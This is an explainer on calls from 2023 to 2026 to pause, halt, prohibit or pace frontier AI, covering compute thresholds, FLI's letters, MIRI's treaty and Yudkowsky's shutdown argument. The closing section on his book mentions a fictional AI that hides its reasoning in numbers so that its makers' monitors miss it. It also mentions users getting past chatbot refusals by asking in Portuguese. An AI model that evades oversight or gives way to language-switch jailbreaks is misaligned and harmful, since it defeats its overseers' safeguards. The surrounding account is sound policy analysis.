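# Calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

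## What does it mean to pause or prohibit frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners, politicians and, by 2026, the companies' own staff have publicly called for a halt, a slowdown or a ban on some part of that work. Some wanted a six-month pause, and others wanted a ban that might last decades. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked only for the means to slow down later if necessary.

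A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by using a relative test. It singles out models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

### Training runs and training compute

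Most of the calls target training, the process that creates a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Software feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

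Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into all this. For a language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from simple bookkeeping. Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass that costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, has the same count. It leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because that typically adds less than 10%.

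Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is just under 10^25, the compute threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Training a model with the same 70 billion parameters would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a 30% error in a company's estimate. Adding 30% to the estimate for this run gives 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

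The formula is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only those active parameters. By that count, Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. The European Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

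The Commission also accepts a total calculated from hardware use, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieved. In one of its examples, a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed used about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Chip counts matter for any enforced halt because an inspector can find a data centre more easily than a model's parameter count. The choice of what to include in the total is partly a matter of convention. Companies must include fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns from, so the smaller model's total can omit much of the computation it depended on.

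Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with both capability and risk. But a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which is a lot for a threshold meant to single out exceptional models. A higher threshold can miss models at the frontier. The US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that.

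### Four demands

Calls since 2023 have been for a temporary pause, an indefinite halt, a prohibition or pacing. These proposals differ in what work would stop, for how long, and who would have to show what before it resumed.

The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a temporary pause. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Other research and the use of products already on the market would continue. The organisers hoped that labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, but they set no conditions for restarting training, such as finishing the protocols. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the wider reforms it wanted "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that "more powerful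 than GPT-4" had no settled meaning. It suggested a compute threshold as one way to define the phrase.

A pause can also end on a condition instead of a date. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work each time a model fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop related work too, and all would resume only once they had adequate precautions in place. A developer would therefore have to show that its precautions were adequate, but only against the danger the test revealed.

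An indefinite halt has no end date and usually covers smaller training runs too. The most complete version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI without exceeding the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

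The ceiling is low. The 70-billion-parameter example above is at six times the limit, and two models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, are at four and five times. Even Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters, exceeds it, at 1.7 × 10^24 in the *UberWeb* figures. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The halt would last until someone established that developers could build superintelligence safely, which they accept could take decades.

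The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on only one kind of AI system. Its signatories want no one to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 would have put it, after six months, on whoever wanted to keep waiting. In practice, a prohibition and an indefinite halt can overlap, and Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one form the statement's prohibition might take. They turn to compute limits because an inspector can measure the size of a training run while it is going on, but can hardly test whether a model is superintelligent before it exists.

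Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that the pacing letter of July 2026, from employees of the frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but does not ask any company to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, and "pacing" from "pause" or "shutdown", allowed so many people to sign.

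Two later proposals would require more of the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on pacing the frontier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* follows up on that call by suggesting figures that outsiders could track. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a series of limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As Kaplan describes the plan, each lab would adopt the common limits for itself and promise not to cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Work would stop only if a lab reached a limit before meeting the milestone. The lab building the model would apparently also decide whether it had met the milestone, unless the promise included outside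 checks.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Proposals to ban it differ on the details. Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses "essentially all cognitive tasks" and adds that the system must significantly outperform people. Scher and colleagues write of AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Bills in legislatures have their own definitions.

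A ban would cover different systems depending on whether its definition says "most" tasks or "all" tasks. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and scientific writing but was poor at handling people might be covered under "most" but not under "all".

Many of the calls also concern recursive self-improvement, a stage before superintelligence in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The fear is that each generation would build the next faster than people could follow. Scher and colleagues therefore want their halt to take effect before anyone builds an AI able to automate AI research, well short of superintelligence. The employees who signed the pacing letter cite the same acceleration as their reason for wanting an option to buy time.

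### The Future of Life Institute before 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. It is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Five people founded it in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015 with a $10 million donation.

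In its first years, FLI did not call for a halt to AI development. In January 2015 it announced an open letter from AI researchers, which Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarized as a case for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more safety work in fields from law to computer security. It proposes no limit on development, which made it easy to sign. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders, Facebook's Yann LeCun, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

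Two years later FLI gathered researchers and entrepreneurs at Asilomar, California, for what *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes as its second conference on the future of AI. The meeting produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), several of which come close to the later demands. Developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", recursively self-improving systems must be under strict controls, and superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. None of the 23 calls for a halt, though Asilomar was associated with an earlier one. Biologists met there in 1975 to set rules for recombinant DNA research after scientists had suspended experiments, and FLI cited that meeting in 2023 to defend its call for a pause.

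FLI's pause letter also quotes the 2017 principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says that nobody was doing so. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, went further and wrote that the thousands who signed at Asilomar agreed that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident of its effects. That overstates what they signed, because the principles contain no such condition.

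OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. FLI's letter is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later.

### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

The table leaves out bills in legislatures.

| Date | Organiser | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Shut down all large training runs worldwide, indefinitely |
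| May 2023 | PauseAI, a campaign group | Pause the training of more powerful general AI systems worldwide until developers can build them safely |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| November 2025 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | Ban training runs above 10^24 operations by international agreement |
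| March 2026 | Future of Life Institute, with a coalition | Prohibit superintelligence until its developers prove it safe, among other measures (the Pro-Human AI Declaration) |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Coordinated pacing of frontier development |
| 22 November 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Common limits that labs cross only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough |

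## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and who signed or objected?

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI nonprofits. According to FLI's FAQ, the other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

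The letter runs to about 600 words. It starts from the premise that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and describes a race between labs to build systems that even their makers cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asks four questions: whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. The first two questions concern harms that people could already picture from GPT-4, while the last two concern systems that nobody had built. Much of the later dispute was about the letter's mix of these two kinds of concern.

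The Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their training compute grew. The institute replied, "That point is now."

The pause was to last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that FLI did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

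The letter asked that independent auditors check the safety protocols written during the pause, and that any system following them be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supports this standard by citing the OECD's AI principles, which say that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker standard. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to make conviction difficult, but a developer could avoid "unreasonable" risk and still leave plenty of doubt about a system's safety.

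Meanwhile, the letter asked developers to help policymakers build a system of governance: regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. At a press conference that week, Bengio said governments and other bodies needed the six months to learn how to audit such systems and verify that they were safe.

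### Compute, the policy paper and the precedents

The compute threshold that FLI suggested in its FAQ of 31 March had no number attached, and OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments that came out on 12 April, relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI training. Cottier's estimate implied that GPT-4 had taken about 7,000% more compute than GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives

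6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

Taken literally, 7,000% more means 71 times as much, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A pause at GPT-4's level would therefore have had a threshold roughly twice the EU AI Act's, and that threshold would have been based on an outsider's guess.

In the paper, FLI explained why it thought compute was the right thing to control. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, only a few companies supplied such chips, and governments could measure computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms. FLI wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of compute only after a developer had completed a risk assessment. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, and firmware on the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. A verifiable pause would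 have needed many of these measures. The United States already licensed chip exports to some countries, but FLI pointed out that this did little to reveal large training runs at home.

Other recommendations had less to do with a pause. Independent auditors would certify powerful general-purpose models before release, and developers of such models would be strictly liable for harm, even if nobody proved negligence. Developers would also have to watermark their models so that they could trace leaks, which Meta had been unable to do when its LLaMA model leaked that March. FLI also wanted much more money for technical safety research. By its figures, about 100 people worldwide worked on the subject full time, while AI had drawn nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022.

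The paper also changed the demand slightly. In it, FLI wrote that it had called for a pause until the labs "have protocols in place" to ensure safety, a condition that does not appear in the letter people signed. FLI again admitted that six months might be too short for its reforms, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while governments worked on them.

FLI argued that a pause was possible by listing earlier technologies that societies had restrained. The letter names human cloning, changes to heritable human DNA, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The policy paper adds the ban on biological weapons and the rules for approving new drugs. Few of these resemble a six-month halt. The biological weapons ban has no end date, and drug approval is a permanent licensing system. The recombinant DNA case from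 the FAQ comes closest, but those scientists were not in a commercial race.

### Who signed, and who did not

Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter of the same day claimed over 30,000. The figures probably differ because FLI had stopped displaying new names until it could check them. The policy paper gives over 20,000 in April, and the letter's PDF gives 27,565 on 5 May. The count on FLI's website has since reached 31,810.

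FLI said the early signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Besides Bengio and Russell, the AI researchers at the top of the list included John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Business signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company that month. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021.

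Other signatories worked professionally on catastrophic risk, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

Few signatories worked for the companies that would have had to pause. Three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories, including Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI. Nobody from OpenAI had signed when Vice published *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Anthropic's spokesman told Kahn only that the company thought it helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

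Some of the early signatures were fake. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the press embargo ended. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too. Vice found that people had also impersonated China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

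The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said people had been able to add false names maliciously because the letter was shared on social media before it was ready. It paused displaying new signatures and said it had directly verified those near the top of the list. FLI now checks email addresses on its open letters, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a vetting team review each name. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. The false names embarrassed FLI, but Bengio, Musk and the other best-known signatories were genuine.

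### Why people signed

Not all genuine signatories fully agreed with the letter. Marcus told Reuters that it was not perfect but that "the spirit is right". Mostaque signed and then tweeted that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 signatories, made up of the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Those without time for an interview could fill in a form. The group came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

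Almost none of these signatories had any real hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most also did not share the fear of an AI apocalypse expressed in the letter. But they agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and that its development could not be left to the free market alone.

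The signatories hoped to influence different people. Some wanted to influence the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which matches FLI's belief that the labs would have liked a pause but felt unable to stop alone. Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Many just wanted the public to pay attention, and Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

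Their worries often included misinformation, along with fraud using cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Their remedies varied as much as their worries. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work, whereas James Koppel, a software engineer most worried about extinction, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humankind.

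Only about a quarter of the people the students emailed contributed, MIT was overrepresented, and every interviewee approved how the paper represented them, so the study cannot show what share of the 30,000 signatories believed in a pause. But it found that FLI's early and most credible supporters included people who thought the central demand was unrealistic or wrong, which makes the length of the list poor evidence of support for a pause itself.

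### Present harms

The sharpest objections came from researchers whose work FLI cited. The letter's first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Bender replied that those risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". She and her co-authors had written about power concentrating in people's hands, systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

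On 31 March the four published a joint statement. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks, but finding them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". According to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded), the harms come from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The four also objected to FLI itself as a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they associated it with a vision in which people colonise space and "create trillions of digital people".

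Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, accepted that AI could contribute to catastrophes such as nuclear war, but said it would not need human-level intelligence to do so. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reported that the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted leaks of personal data and the unpaid use of artists' work among the neglected harms.

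FLI denied that it was unconcerned about such harms. In its FAQ, it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, and called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing someone meant only that that person endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This was a weak answer to Bender, because she disputed the sentence itself. The sentence says that extensive research has shown the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", but her paper was about language models that had no such intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

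The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests, since both wanted watermarks and outside scrutiny of developers. But as Gebru pointed out, FLI's central demand did nothing about GPT-4, which would have stayed in use during the pause. It is hard to establish whether the letter drew attention away from existing harms. Many of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees signed because of those harms, but their motives are weak evidence of what the public took from the headlines.

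Narayanan made a more testable prediction, that hype about dangerous capabilities would lead companies to further restrict access to their models. This came true only partly. The most advanced models mostly stayed closed, but developers also released many strong ones for anyone to download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in 2025.

### Who would stop, and what exactly

Bill Gates told Reuters in early April, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). He questioned who was supposed to stop, whether every country would agree, and why they should. He saw huge benefits in AI and preferred to identify the "tricky areas". Microsoft, which he co-founded, had put a further $10 billion into OpenAI that January.

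FLI had already answered part of this in its FAQ, saying that the pause was for all leading labs, of which there were very few, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a pause of exactly six months, but less so for a pause of "at least" six months or one that lasts until the labs have adequate protocols. In FLI's own newsletter, Akhil compared the letter with nuclear physicists' 1945 petitions against dropping the atomic bomb on Japanese cities, and asked how likely labs under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to stop.

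Gates was right about this. No leading lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" in its *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published on 30 May. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) conceded that voluntary restraint would not be enough, concluding that developers were committed above all to speed and competitive advantage and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. Since no government tried a moratorium, the episode is not evidence of whether one would have worked.

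Speaking at MIT on 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with parts of the letter but said that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, the model many people assumed the letter was meant to stop. Altman said that the claim was false and that OpenAI would not start "for some time", but the company made no public commitment of the kind FLI wanted.

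Altman also said that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out" (The Decoder, 2023). Narayanan, whose objections otherwise had little in common with Altman's, had a similar worry that GPT-4 would make damaging mistakes once companies connected it to the internet through plugins. The letter does not discuss this. FLI's policy paper, published the day before Altman spoke, does mention plugins as a reason for clearer liability, but it has much more detail on how to control compute.

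Even so, later developments supported the objection. DeepSeek-R1, released less than two years later, took under a fifth of the compute estimated above for GPT-4, yet it solves mathematics problems far beyond the ability of the March 2023 GPT-4. A rule that stopped only training runs larger than GPT-4's would have allowed it. FLI had acknowledged that better algorithms would reduce the compute a given model needs. That reduction would have been small over six months, but it becomes a serious problem for any longer pause that defines power by compute alone.

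Two months after the letter, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a halt to any work. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly offered more nuance than the letter he had criticised.

### Signalling and exaggeration

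Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling that had changed nothing. FLI argued against such criticism that the letter could "help channel the political will" for slower reforms. In its FAQ, FLI cited as early evidence that UNESCO had used the letter to press member states on AI ethics, and that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The second example is weak because the centre's president, Marc Rotenberg, signed the letter.

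Hoffman was right that the labs did not change course. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have agreed that they were sending a signal, but they thought it was worth sending. Whether the signal was empty depends on what governments did next.

Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher and founder of Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, and that a halt was unrealistic unless governments enforced it, which he opposed as anti-competitive and bad innovation policy. LeCun, whose signature someone had forged, said he disagreed with the letter's premise. In an online discussion with Ng on 7 April, he argued that governments should regulate AI products but not research. Bender and Narayanan had also accused FLI of hype, but they wanted more regulation of existing systems, while Ng and LeCun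 mainly feared losing the benefits of new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in TIME that he had refused to sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

FLI replied to the charge of exaggeration that it knew of no natural law that would prevent AI from matching the best humans at almost any task, and that the labs openly said this was their goal. FLI conceded that it might be wrong about the timing, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. Ng and LeCun could accept all of that and still object, because a pause would certainly delay AI's benefits, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never happen.

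Since then, capabilities have grown much as FLI feared. By July 2026 many of the companies' own employees were worried enough to sign the pacing letter. Humanity has not lost control of its civilization, but we cannot infer from that how large the risk was in 2023 or is now.

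## Who asked for a full shutdown instead of a six-month pause?

On 29 March 2023, while the press was covering the pause letter, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now known as MIRI. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter, though he respected those who had and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none.

The letter was about AI that could compete with people, but Yudkowsky was worried about AI smarter than people. He thought a lab might build it without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie. He expected that if anyone built it under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that developers do not know how to make a system care about people, and that one that did not care would use their atoms for something else, even if it did not hate them. He compared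 people's chances of stopping it to a ten-year-old's chances of beating a chess program.

He thought six months would not help because the safety work could take decades. Getting from the first idea of AI to GPT-4 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from failed attempts, but he argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill them. He also knew of no plan that a pause would give people time to finish. OpenAI intended to have a future AI solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan.

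The figure of 30 years is a guess, and the essay is too short to establish that an uncaring AI is the likely result, though Yudkowsky had argued for that at length elsewhere. For a reader who accepts both premises, a six-month pause is too short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over the years as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

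### The White House and the charge of violence

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read the line about everyone dying to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter. Jean-Pierre said that a "comprehensive process" was under way, mentioned the administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and thanked Doocy "for the drama". She had just given much the same answer about the pause letter, so the exchange is weak evidence of how seriously officials took either text. It did put the claim on national news, and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted the essay at length.

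Critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges on Twitter within two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about what enforcing his treaty could require so that people could argue it was not worth it. He argued that calling this "violence" blurred the difference between lawful and unlawful force. On nuclear weapons, he said he meant that countries should destroy a rogue data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

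The essay's wording supports Yudkowsky on the nuclear point, and it does not encourage private individuals to attack anyone. It is harder to settle whether states may bomb a country that never joined their treaty. He conceded that this would be extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

People who shared his fears were divided. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers objected that attacking non-signatories goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. Daniel Eth replied that a country that violated the ban on biological weapons without having signed it might also face military force, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Another participant, "genuinely frightened of AGI", thought the plan made sense for someone who believed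 doom was 99% likely, but put the odds below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level. A small added risk of nuclear war seems worth accepting to avoid near-certain extinction, but at lower odds the case depends on how much the halt would reduce the danger and whether something less drastic would do.

### From research to advocacy

The critic Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence. He soon came to fear superintelligence, and the institute turned to making it safe. By 2022 he had given up on that too. Lawfare quotes a post from that year in which he declared survival "unattainable".

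In April 2024, the institute announced in its MIRI newsletter that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. The staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down", which meant convincing the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide.

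One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for technical research could do this sort of work. MIRI hired and reorganised. A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the same forum, described a new governance team, some work in Washington, and "much less" alignment research than before.

### The book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that reached the New York Times bestseller list. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI system more than they design it, because training sets the parameters, and that nobody chooses its goals. Training also favours systems that pursue goals persistently. Yudkowsky and Soares think those goals will almost certainly differ from human ones, and that a superintelligence would take the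 resources people need to live.

Much depends on whether safeguards that work on weak AI systems will also work on strong ones. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and its makers' alarms for dangerous thoughts don't go off. The book also describes a real case in which companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals.

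The book drew unusual endorsements. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recommended it as a clear account of the risks, though he did not mention a halt in his blurb. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, wanted governments to take "collective and effective action".

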